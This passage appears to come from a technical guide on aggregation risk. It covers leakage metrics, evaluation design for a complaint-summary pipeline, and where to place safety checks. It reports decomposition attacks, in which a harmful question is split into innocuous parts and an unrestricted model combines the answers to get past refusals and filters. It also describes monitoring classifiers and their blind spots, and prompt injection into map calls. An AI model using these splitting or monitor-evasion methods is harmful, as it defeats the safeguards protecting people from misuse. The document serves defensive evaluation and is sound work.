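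Checking whether the supervisor guesses correctly would miss much of this change. If belief in the right person rose from 0.40 to 0.90, that person might be the supervisor's best guess both before and after. A finer measure is the logarithm of the final belief divided by the initial belief:

log ratio = log(final belief / initial belief)

This has a flaw too. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 are both ninefold, so they get the same score. In the first case the reader still thinks the conclusion is almost certainly false, while in the second the reader is nearly sure of it. Glukhov and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the log ratio by the final belief:

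leakage = final belief × log(final belief / initial belief)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

| Initial belief | Final belief | Log ratio | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.055 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

If 0.30 is the highest belief that any single summary produces, the full set leaks 13 times as much as the most revealing summary. The difference, 0.67 nats, is the aggregation gap when leakage is the harm score. This measure also avoids much of the problem of the knowledgeable combiner, because the initial belief includes what the reader already knew.

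The last row shows that the risk can be serious even when leakage is low. A supervisor who was already 60% sure learns little from the summary but still ends up 70% sure, and may retaliate. Leakage measures only what the replies added, so a company that wants to prevent retaliation should also set a limit on the final belief. Leakage also doesn't account for how harmful the forbidden conclusion is. Revealing who complained about canteen food can produce the same score as revealing who reported an assault.

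The formula gives odd results when the replies mislead the reader. If the probability the supervisor assigns to the true complainant falls from 0.25 to 0.09, the leakage is −0.09 nats. If it falls to zero, the leakage is zero, the same as if the supervisor had read nothing. A supervisor who is certain that the wrong colleague complained could do harm that this score doesn't measure.

Someone also has to estimate the beliefs. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option from the attacking model. A developer could give a test model the staff list and ask for a probability for each employee, but those probabilities may not match what a colleague would believe.

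A 2024 experiment compared splitting a harmful question into smaller ones with a jailbreak method called PAIR. Both methods were used to attack Llama 3.1 70B, protected by filters, with questions about biology and chemistry. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for PAIR. The chemistry scores were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, splitting leaked about twice as much as PAIR in both subjects. On average, the filters raised at most 0.34 flags per splitting attack and up to 2.07 per PAIR attack. The leakage scores cover each attack as a whole, so they don't show how much of the leakage came from combining replies.

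### A limit on what many replies can reveal

A company can measure the leakage from its final summary directly, but a model provider often can't measure the total leakage from its replies because it doesn't know which ones a user will combine. It would be useful to limit the leakage of each reply and calculate the worst possible total. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) applied this approach to software, deriving limits on a whole system's leakage from the leakage of its components, because the leakage of a large system can take too much computation to calculate directly.

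The limit from Glukhov and colleagues mentioned earlier does this for expected leakage, the average over the replies the system might give. For k replies that each leak at most ε on average, the full formula is:

total expected leakage ≤ kε + the sum, for replies 2 to k, of I(this reply; earlier replies | the answer)

I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero if they are unrelated. The vertical bar means the calculation treats the answer to the forbidden question as already known. Together, two replies leak what the first reveals alone, plus what the second reveals to someone who has read the first. The second reply can reveal more to that reader than it would alone, and the extra term is meant to cover the difference.

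A small example shows why the term is necessary. A computer picks two random bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The secret is their parity, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. One reply reveals A and another reveals B. Someone who knows only A or only B still has an even chance of guessing the secret, so each reply alone leaks nothing and ε is zero. Together, the replies reveal the secret completely, which is a leakage of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if both values of the secret are forbidden knowledge.

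A and B are independent, but once someone knows the secret, which is their parity, A determines B. If the parity is 1 and A is 0, then B must be 1. The dependence term is therefore 0.69 nats. The individual leakages add up to zero, so the limit is 2 × 0 + 0.69, exactly the amount that A and B leak together.

Pseudonyms can create the same situation in the complaints file. A summary might state that PERSON_7 complained, and a separate table that PERSON_7 is Sarah Archer. If the software assigned the numbers at random and the table covers all staff, neither document alone gives any clue to who complained, but a reader with both can tell it was Archer.

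Details such as a department, a town and a joining year are different because they are all fixed once the complainant is known, which makes the dependence term zero. The expected leakage of the three together therefore can't exceed the sum of their individual expected leakages. But this limit applies to the average, and the leakage for one person can be higher. In the earlier example, the department and the town supplied about 11 bits between them, but for someone who is the department's only commuter from that town, the pair supplies the full 13.3 bits.

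The published limit also needs a correction, because it counts only the forbidden answers and can fail when other answers are permitted. Suppose the secret is 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, and only learning that it is 1 is forbidden. Two replies each look like a coin toss, but they differ if the secret is 1 and match if it is 0. Each reply leaks nothing alone, and the dependence term, counted only for the forbidden value, is 0.17 nats. The expected leakage is 0.35 nats, twice the published limit. The limit holds if both ε and the dependence term include permitted answers as well as forbidden ones.

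### What the reader already knows

Any such limit depends on assumptions about what the reader already knows. In the parity example, someone who already knows A learns the secret from B alone, and accounting for that person raises ε from zero to 0.69 nats. Glukhov and colleagues define ε as the worst case over a chosen set of starting beliefs, so the guarantee covers only readers whose beliefs the provider included.

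*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) notes that database researchers responded to this problem with very conservative assumptions. They introduced differential privacy for a setting where an attacker knows every entry in the database except one. A company making a similar assumption would treat the reader as a close colleague who knows the complainant's town, shift and joining year but not the department. A summary that is safe to show to strangers could fail that test by naming the department.

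### What the limit costs harmless users

A strict limit on leakage also restricts what harmless people can learn, as the safeguard that often returned a blank showed. The more general result from Glukhov and colleagues, described earlier in words, can be written as a formula for any safeguard that keeps expected leakage below ε:

information a harmless user gains ≤ ε + D + P

- D is how uncertain someone would still be about the harmless user's question if they knew the answer to the forbidden one.
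- P is how much the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

The safeguard has to protect every forbidden question against every assumed attacker, so the combination with the smallest D + P sets the limit.

Suppose the managers want to know which of 12 equally large departments a complaint came from, and the forbidden question is who complained. Anyone who knew the complainant would also know the department, so D is zero. If the company forbids any increase in confidence about any employee, P is zero too. With ε at 0.05 nats, the managers can gain at most 0.05 of the 2.48 nats needed to learn the department, or 2%.

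This rule is much stricter than the company needs. If the managers learn the department, about 833 employees remain possible, and nobody is close to being identified. The probability they assign to the true complainant rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 833, which is a leakage of 0.003 nats. The total is large only because the measure's general form adds the leakage for every forbidden answer, and 833 names at 0.003 nats each come to 2.48 nats.

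How much harmless users lose therefore depends on how the company defines the forbidden conclusion. Counting only suspicion of the true complainant would let managers learn the department, but it would ignore the harm of suspecting the wrong person. A limit on how strongly managers end up suspecting any one employee, rightly or wrongly, would match the company's aim better. It could let them learn the department and still block a summary that left one likely suspect.

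### How the US government treats harmless items that reveal a secret together

Governments faced a similar problem long before language models. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets two conditions:

- It meets the order's standards for classification.
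- The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

Among other things, the standards require that an official be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the federal office that oversees classification, said in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that it defines the current rules. The implementing regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, also refer to section 1.7 of the order.

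The rule sets a limit on the whole and also compares the whole with its parts. An aggregation gap measures only the difference between them, so it can be large even when the final output is harmless. A limit on the whole alone can't show whether the harm came from the combination or from a single item, which would then need protection itself. The order's reference to an "association or relationship" also fits the complaints file well, because the new fact in the final summary is often that three details concern the same person.

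The Defense Department manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) warns officials not to classify a compilation merely because it gathers a large amount of information in one place, unless they can explain the damage. The combination has to reveal something new. By the same reasoning, a 400-page file isn't more harmful than its individual pages just because it is long.

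Some classification experts have rejected the idea that harmless items can add up to a harmful whole. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991) argued that if releasing each item does no damage, the total damage from releasing them all must also be zero. If a collection does reveal a secret, Quist argued, officials should already have classified at least one of the items. Quist was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, and wrote when an earlier classification order was in force.

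The parity example shows that the arithmetic is flawed, because two replies that each reveal nothing can together reveal everything. Quist also acknowledged a possible exception when officials weigh risks against benefits. The risks of releasing several items may add up in full while their benefits overlap, so each release could look worthwhile even though releasing them all is not.

Quist's practical argument is stronger. An adversary who can obtain every item can also combine them, so classifying the government's own compilation may achieve little. The alternative is to withhold one essential item. For example, the company could remove the complainant's town from every summary, which would leave about 17 other employees who fit the remaining details. The managers would lose a detail that is harmless in most complaints, but they probably don't need it.

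Quist also distinguished compilations that only collect existing items from those to which an expert adds information. This distinction resembles the test for whether the combiner itself supplies the harm. The two kinds of compilation can be hard to tell apart. In a 1978 case, a court let the National Security Council withhold a list that included unclassified report titles, and suggested that a list in scrambled order might be treated differently. Quist concluded that the dates and sequence had added information. A reduce step could also add information by arranging one person's complaints by date.

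In another case, a reporter asked the US Army for resource ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release them, partly because different people could have requested them one at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused. In 1982 an appeals court sided with the Army, although Quist thought the court relied mainly on the Army's assurance that it had always treated the information as classified. The Army assumed it could recognise separate requests as parts of one attempt, and doing this is also the main difficulty for a model provider.

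### Choosing a measure

The company should start by measuring the probability that a reader can identify a complainant from the final summary, because identification is the harm it wants to prevent. If the probability is too high, the aggregation gap can help the company decide whether to change the map prompts or the reduce step. Misuse uplift is more useful to a provider deciding whether to restrict a model.

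| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Is the combined output more harmful than its worst part? | Aggregation gap, reported with both scores | Uneven scales and a combiner's own knowledge can distort it |
| Does access to the model help people complete harmful tasks? | Misuse uplift | It depends on what they could do without the model |
| How much do the replies strengthen a reader's belief in a forbidden conclusion? | Impermissible information leakage | A reader who was already suspicious can end up nearly certain despite low leakage |
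| How much could separate replies reveal if nobody can inspect them together? | The limit for k replies, counting all possible answers | It covers the average case and only the prior knowledge assumed |
| Should someone withhold a document whose items are each safe to release? | The two conditions in section 1.7(e) | Withholding it achieves little if readers can collect the items themselves |

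## Running the comparison: test conditions, controls, graders and results

If a reader can identify 34 of 100 complainants from the company's final summaries, the company knows it has a problem but not what caused it. The cause could be the combination of map answers, one careless answer, the reduce model's own knowledge, or facts that any manager can look up. A controlled comparison can separate these explanations by scoring the same harmful outcome under six conditions.

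### Fixing the outcome and the scoring first

The tester should write down what counts as harm, and how to score it, before reading any outputs, because someone who chooses the definition afterwards can easily pick one that produces the expected result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes agreeing on the method before collecting data as best practice. It also calls for separate data for adjusting prompts and for the final test.

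In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), Bu, Peng and colleagues studied pipelines in which several model calls each handle one stage of a maths problem. They thought they had a rule for predicting which stage would lose the most accuracy, and they sealed their predictions before the last test. Of the four predictions that distinguished their rule from a simpler one, three failed and the test of the fourth was void. Without the sealed record, they could have adjusted the rule to fit the results.

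For the complaints file, the harmful outcome is that a reader's first guess names the right complainant. The company knows who complained, so ordinary code can score each guess. The company assembles 44 test files of about 400 pages each from old complaints, uses four to adjust the prompts, assigns 20 to the first test and keeps 20 in reserve. In each test file, a personnel officer picks five complainants whose stories a good summary should include, which gives 100 cases per test.

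A model on the company's own hardware plays a curious manager. For each case, it receives the staff list, a cue of a few words such as "the complaint about the loading-bay door", and whatever text the condition allows. The company decides in advance to release summaries only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the identification rate is below 10%.

### The six conditions

One control gives the model the whole task in a single prompt. A provider testing for misuse submits the full harmful request. If the model answers it, an attacker doesn't need to split the request, and the ordinary safeguards are at fault. A company testing for privacy leaks has the model summarise the whole file in one long call, under the same privacy instruction. If that summary reveals as many people as the split version does, splitting the file isn't the cause.

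Scoring **each sub-call's output alone** rules out a leak in a single answer, which an item-level filter could have stopped. The highest of 28 imperfect scores tends to be too high, as explained earlier, so the tester should use one round of readings to find the most revealing answer for each case and a fresh round to score it.

**The aggregate output.** The reader receives exactly what the managers would receive, after the normal collapse and reduce steps.

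One control gives the reduce model its usual instructions but no map answers, to show how much it can supply from its own knowledge. In a misuse test, the equivalent is to give the whole task to the weaker, unrestricted model that would otherwise combine the answers. It's best to replace the missing answers with irrelevant text of similar length, because length alone can affect a model. Bu and colleagues ran a similar check, replacing nearly all the words of a maths problem with blanks while keeping its layout. None of the three models they tested gained anything from the blanked version.

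Uplift is measured against what a web search yields, so everybody should have the same search tools and only access to the model should vary. For the complaints file, the search should include sources that a manager can consult, such as shift rotas.

As a control, the tester runs a harmless task of the same length and structure as the harmful one, both whole and in parts. If splitting improves this task too, a rise in harmful results may only mean that the pipeline does better work in general. Splitting usually makes performance worse, however. On a set of competition maths problems, Bu and colleagues found that gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% in one call and 45.0% in a chain of four calls that each saw only the previous call's output. A chain may lose more accuracy than parallel sub-calls would, so the tester should measure the effect in the actual pipeline.

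### Graders who don't know the condition

Many harmful outcomes have no answer key, so a person or a model has to score the outputs against a rubric. This grader should not know which condition produced a text. A grader who expects the combined output to be worse may read it more suspiciously and so create the gap the test is supposed to measure. Format can also reveal the condition, for example if only final summaries have headings, so the tester should remove the labels, put all the texts in one layout and shuffle them.

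A model grader also needs checking against people, and simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose that a model and a person each label 10 of 100 texts harmful, and agree on 90 of the 100. Random labelling at the same rates would produce agreement on 82. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model and the person agree on only five harmful labels.

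People disagree with one another too, so it is fair to compare a model grader's agreement with people to the agreement among people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), κ was 0.71 between a model grader and six annotators, and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. *Chain of Risk* (2026) checked grading on 80 examples balanced across types of failure. For judgements of models' reasoning, κ was 0.71 between graders and people, and 0.62 among the people.

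A grader's average agreement with humans can hide poor agreement on some criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a κ of 0.74 between the majority vote of three model graders and the human consensus, but κ on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. Agreement can also fall sharply on harder material. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's κ with human annotators fell from 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts to 0.24 on altered ones. Similarly, a grader that reliably detects names may miss a person who can be identified only by combining three details, which would make the aggregate output look safer than it is. The human check therefore needs to include texts from every condition.

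The model that plays the manager needs the same check. Suppose managers who are allowed to read complaints, but haven't read these, guess in 30 of the cases. If they name 11 complainants and the model names 10, the model is a reasonable stand-in. If they name 16, the company would have to add about 20 percentage points to the model's result. The International Network mentions a more refined version of this correction, called prediction-powered inference.

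### Invented results for the complaints file

| Condition | What the reader sees | Identified, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | A summary by one call that read the whole file | 12 complainants |
| Single sub-calls | The most revealing map answer | 5 complainants |
| Aggregate output | The pipeline's final summary | 34 complainants |
| Combiner alone | A summary written without any map answers | 3 complainants |
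| Search only | Web pages and shift rotas, but no summary | 4 complainants |
| Matched harmless task | A summary of machine faults, with a faulty machine to identify | 61 machines (one call), 52 machines (pipeline) |

The final summary identifies 29 more complainants than the individual map answers do. Prior knowledge can't explain much of this, because the reader names only three or four people without the map answers. Splitting seems to matter, since one long call exposes 12 people. But the pipeline's summaries don't simply contain more detail, because they identify fewer machines than the single call's. A likely explanation is that the long call's input showed which details belonged to the same person, so the model left some out, while the input to each map call did not show this.

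The 100 cases come from 20 files, and one bad summary can expose all five complainants in its file. If results within a file have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 cases are equivalent to about 71 independent ones (100/(1 + 4 × 0.1)). The 95% interval for the final summary is then 24% to 46%.

This is a Wilson interval, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. If nobody is identified in 100 cases, the usual formula, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though identification were impossible. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model for clustered cases like these, so the adjustment to 71 cases is only a rough substitute.

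### Leaving out one answer at a time

To find out which map answers matter, the tester removes them one at a time, reruns the reduce step after each removal and scores the new summary. With 28 map answers, this takes 28 extra reduce calls per file, or several times as many if the model's wording varies from run to run.

Take the complainant whose department, town and joining year appear in three different map answers. Using the shares of staff given earlier, the chances of a correct guess are:

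| Map answers supplied | Chance of naming the complainant |
|---|---|
| All | 82% |
| All except the one with the department | 5% |
| All except the one with the town | 6% |
| All except the one with the joining year | 20% |

The three removals lower the chance by 77, 76 and 62 percentage points. These numbers add up to far more than 82, so they can't be each detail's share of the risk. Removing any one detail gives most of the protection, which supports the earlier suggestion to withhold only the town.

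The method fails when two map answers contain the same detail. If both mention the town, removing either answer changes nothing, and both look harmless. Testing every pair would take 378 reduce calls per file. Removing one type of detail, such as towns, from all the map answers at once takes fewer calls.

Guessing which part to fix is risky. Helping the earliest possible call can make results worse, even though all the later calls depend on it. Bu and colleagues tested a chain that lost information at a known point, and let one call see the original problem again. On the competition maths problems, showing the problem to the call before the loss gave worse results than no repair for all seven models, while showing it to the call after the loss worked better in every case.

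### Release, change the format or stop

A 34% rate is too high for the company to release the summaries. One long call wouldn't solve the problem either, because the interval for its 12% rate extends to about 22%. Suppose removing towns from the map answers protects 27 of the 34 people, and replacing exact joining years with "under five years" or "five years or more" protects another five. The company then makes both changes to the map form.

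The company then has to test the new format on the 20 reserved files, because it chose the change to suit the first 20. The reader identifies two of 100 complainants from the final summaries, with an interval of 0.4% to 8.5%, and the managers identify none in their 30 cases. The reader again names four from the rotas and web pages alone, so the summaries add no detectable risk. The result meets the rule, so the company can release summaries in this format.

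If the new format had still exposed 15 people, and the only remaining fix was to remove the department, the company should stop, because summaries without the department would not be useful enough. It could publish counts of complaints instead, or have a personnel officer write the summary. It might also reasonably refuse to release any format that exposed even one person who had reported an assault.

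### BSD, the fullest published comparison

The 50 biology questions that Brown and colleagues used to compare jailbreaks with splitting come from BSD, short for Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. Besides the two requirements mentioned earlier, that weak models fail a question and guarded models refuse it, strong models without strict safeguards had to be able to answer it. The three filters removed nearly all the candidates:

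| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,800 |
| Three strong models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained Claude model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models usually get it wrong | 50 |

About 1% of the candidates survived, or 0.7% if the total was 7,500, as an appendix lists. Agreement among three models replaces an expert's answer key, so a mistake that all three share counts as correct. However, across ten models, BSD scores correlated strongly with ability on other biology tests (rank correlation 0.94).

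These are the results from asking directly and from the better of the two splitting methods, in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small unrestricted model, combined the answers:

| Guarded model | Correct, asked directly | Correct, through parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
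| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Splitting generally helped most with the models that gave the fewest correct answers when asked directly. o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions, gained only 3.5 percentage points.

An alternative explanation is that splitting uses more computation, which often improves answers. Splitting did worse than asking directly on the harmless questions mentioned earlier, which suggests otherwise, but those questions were easier than BSD's, so the comparison is imperfect. On the BSD questions themselves, the small model scored between 27.6% and 33.2% when it answered the parts without help from a strong one. This is little better than guessing among four options, so the extra calls alone achieved very little.

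That second check also makes the effect look smaller. GPT-5's score rose by 49 points, but much of the rise comes from replacing refusals with guesses. A person with only the small model could already score about 30%, so GPT-5 added about 20 points. A score of 50.6% is what someone would get by knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest.

Better combiners reduce the benefit further. Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone can download, scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without help, though part of that high score arises because a Qwen3 model had helped decide which answers were correct. Even so, an attacker would do better using either Qwen model alone than using GPT-5 with the small combiner. GPT-5's help raised Llama 3.1 405B's score more, from 34% to 71%, partly because Llama refused many of the questions when working alone.

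BSD covers four of the six conditions. It has no web-search condition, and it doesn't measure how much harm each part does alone, so it can't be used to calculate an aggregation gap.

### How much can 50 questions show?

Brown and colleagues report GPT-5's score through parts as 50.6 ± 2.2, from five runs. The standard error for a proportion p measured on n questions is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.506 and n at 50, this is 7.1 percentage points, more than three times the reported spread.

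Running the same 50 questions again shows how much the model's answers vary, but not how the score would change with another 50 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population and recommends reporting the standard error calculated on that basis.

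The five runs reduce the error somewhat by averaging out part of the variation in the answers. If 2.2 is the standard error across runs, the standard error for new questions is about 5.5 points. If 2.2 is the standard deviation, the standard error for new questions is 6.8 points. Using the larger estimate, the true score for similar questions could plausibly be between 37% and 64%.

The contrast with asking directly is still clear, since one correct answer out of 50 has an interval that ends at about 10%. But the original splitting method's 45.3% could easily differ from 50.6% by chance. The 20-point benefit over the small model is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly 1 to 39 points if the two scores are treated as single runs on separate sets of questions. Comparing them question by question would probably narrow the interval, because both scores come from the same 50 questions.

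### From multiple choice to real harm

Multiple choice makes scoring easy, but it gives the attacker a list that contains the right answer. Real misuse also requires someone to know what to ask, notice mistakes and carry out physical work, which can be much harder than answering questions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had language models with beginners who had only the internet. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the group with models scored 27.7% and the internet-only group scored 5.1%. On a test with long written answers, they scored 53.4% and 58.2% respectively, so the models gave no measurable benefit on that test.

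In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners working in a real laboratory to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models with their safety classifiers turned off. The tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

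That result doesn't prove that the models were useless, because only nine people finished the sequence and the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a rate 2.6 times as high. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. But Hong and colleagues give a good reason not to read BSD's 50.6% as the chance that someone could cause harm. That figure shows only that GPT-5 passes on useful knowledge when asked in parts.

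### Results for newer models

The DecompBench results from Kothamasu and colleagues, described earlier, cover newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and don't rely on multiple choice.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 600 harmful goals. Each model received five questions per goal, and a separate model with its refusals disabled combined the answers. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19.2%, for which it still gave some useful information. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the combined answers from larger models were often more useful for the harmful goal than those from the smallest ones.

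Four model graders made these comparisons blind, with the two texts labeled only A and B, but they often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, all four chose the same winner for only 20.5% of the goals, and κ was 0.07. Liao and colleagues did not have humans check the graders.

They also had graders score each combined answer separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98, but Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, averaged 0.85. Such a high score for a weak model suggests that the graders were too generous or that the combiner supplied much of the content itself. They told the combiner to use only the answers it received, but they didn't run it without those answers to check whether it did. That test would have taken one extra call to the combiner for each goal.

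## Placing checks when one operator controls the whole pipeline

The company can rerun any step of its pipeline or add a safety check there. A check can cover the request before it is split, each sub-call, the combined answers, or the whole sequence of requests and answers. The table shows how many tokens a checking model would have to read in each case for the complaints file, using the 28 map calls, two collapse calls and one reduce call from the earlier example.

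| Place | What the check reads | What it can catch | What it misses | Tokens to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request before splitting | The purpose and the plan | A task that is harmful as stated | Harm that comes from the file's contents | A few hundred |
| Each sub-call | One request and its answer | A name in an answer, or an instruction obeyed from a hostile complaint | Details spread over several answers | 244,000 for the map step |
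| Combined answers | All the map answers, or the final summary | Details that identify someone in combination | Anything the map step left out | 14,000 for the map answers, 1,000 for the summary |
| Whole sequence | Every request and answer | Patterns that build up over several steps | Small details lost in a long record | 264,000 if read once, 3.5 million if reread after every map call |

The checks on the request and on the combined answers use by far the least compute. They are also the most useful against harms that splitting hides, because each covers text that no map call contains.

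### The request and the plan

A harmful purpose is easiest to recognise before the request is split. In the DecompBench tests, most models refused nearly all the harmful tasks when given them whole, but only a few when given them in parts. An operator who has the whole request should therefore check it before splitting it.

This check can't detect harm that comes from the data. A request to summarise complaints without revealing who complained is harmless, but the risk depends on what people wrote in the complaints.

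The splitter can also change the task after the check. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied systems in which one model rewrites a user's question and passes it to another. When the question concerned *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, GPT-5 asked the second model for the release year of a film with that title. Even a correct answer to the rewritten question can be wrong for the user. When GPT-5 specified what kind of work a recent book was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. These were innocent mistakes, but a model that rewrites a task could just as easily drop the instruction to leave out names.

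The check should therefore also cover the plan, meaning the requests the splitter is about to send. If a developer's code splits the task, the plan is the same on every run, so one approval is enough until somebody changes it. If a model splits the task, it may write a new plan each time, so each plan needs its own check.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) recommends this position for multi-agent systems because the lead agent's record contains every request it sent to a subagent.

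The size of the parts also affects how well a check works. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested CoAct-1, in which one model plans and another operates a computer through its screen. Only the planner was an effective defence, because the parts that reached the operating model lacked the context that made the task unsafe. The researchers then varied the limit on steps per part across 80 tasks. With a limit of two steps, the planner sent small parts over ten turns, and with a limit of 20, it sent a single large part. The planner refused more often when the parts were larger. It also sometimes replaced a harmful part with a safe one or stopped before an irreversible step, but it did neither with the smallest parts. This is a reason not to split instructions more finely than the work requires.

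Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has checks of this kind in its auto mode, where a classifier approves actions instead of the user. According to InfoQ (2026), one check runs before a subagent starts a delegated task and can block the task if it doesn't fit the user's intent. A second check runs when the subagent returns its results, but it can only give a warning. A document pipeline needs a stricter check on the results, because a harmless map prompt can produce an answer that identifies someone.

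### Reading each answer together with its request

A check on a sub-call can read the request, the answer or both. Anthropic's earlier safety classifiers judged requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks got past them with answers that looked harmful only when read alongside the request. The replacement, called an exchange classifier, first judges the request alone, then judges the answer alongside the request as the model writes.

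The same weakness can affect the complaints file. Suppose a map answer attributes a complaint to "the second driver on the March rota". The answer contains no name, but the chunk contains the rota. A check that reads both can detect that the answer identifies someone.

To compare the two systems, Anthropic had people try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. But with so few vulnerabilities found, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if the systems were equally strong.

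The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old system. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing power required by using two stages. A classifier that needed less computing power read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one. A false alarm in the first stage led only to a check by the second classifier, so the first classifier could be oversensitive without causing many refusals.

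In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that requires almost no compute. It passed 5.5% of a month's real traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. A company can build a similar probe only if it has access to the model's internal activity, which usually means running an open-weight model itself.

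A low false-positive rate matters more when a pipeline makes many calls. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and the errors are independent, 25% of harmless files will trigger at least one false alarm across 28 map calls. With a separate call for each of 400 complaints, 98% will. At a rate of 0.05%, these shares fall to 1.4% and 18%. A check for identifying details in complaints would probably raise more false alarms than Anthropic's system, which screens ordinary traffic for help with weapons.

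The model that wrote an answer can also help check it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't cover harm that both missed.

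The assessment comes after the reply, but the software in a map-reduce pipeline can hold every map answer until its assessment arrives. More seriously, the model has read the hostile text it is supposed to report, so an injected instruction that corrupts its answer might corrupt its assessment too. It is safer to have a separate model check as well.

Exchange classifiers and self-assessment both work within one conversation, and each map call is a separate conversation. During the map step, neither check can connect a detail from chunk 4 with one from chunk 19. The reduce request contains all the map answers, or collapsed versions of them, so an exchange classifier that reads the reduce call also checks the combination.

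### Telling each sub-call what the task is for

A developer can give the map calls more context by stating the overall purpose in every prompt, for example that managers will read the final summary and must not learn who complained. A 30-token sentence adds only 840 tokens across 28 calls, and it gives the model a reason to leave out a driver's place on a rota as well as the driver's name.

There is little evidence on how much this helps. The CoAct-1 results suggest that missing context weakens a model's judgement, but they don't show how much a stated purpose would restore it. The studies of extra context described earlier had mixed results. Even with the purpose included, a map call still lacks the other 27 chunks.

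The purpose may be private. If the managers want the summary because they are considering dismissing the night-shift supervisor, including that reason in the prompt sends it to the model's provider 28 times and leaves it in the logs. The model's answers may also partly reveal it, as they did with the secret numbers in the leakage experiments.

An injected instruction in the document could also make the model copy the stated purpose into its answer, unless the map calls must use a fixed answer form. Even with a form, the instruction could exploit the purpose, for instance by telling the model to falsify whatever entries matter most to the investigation.

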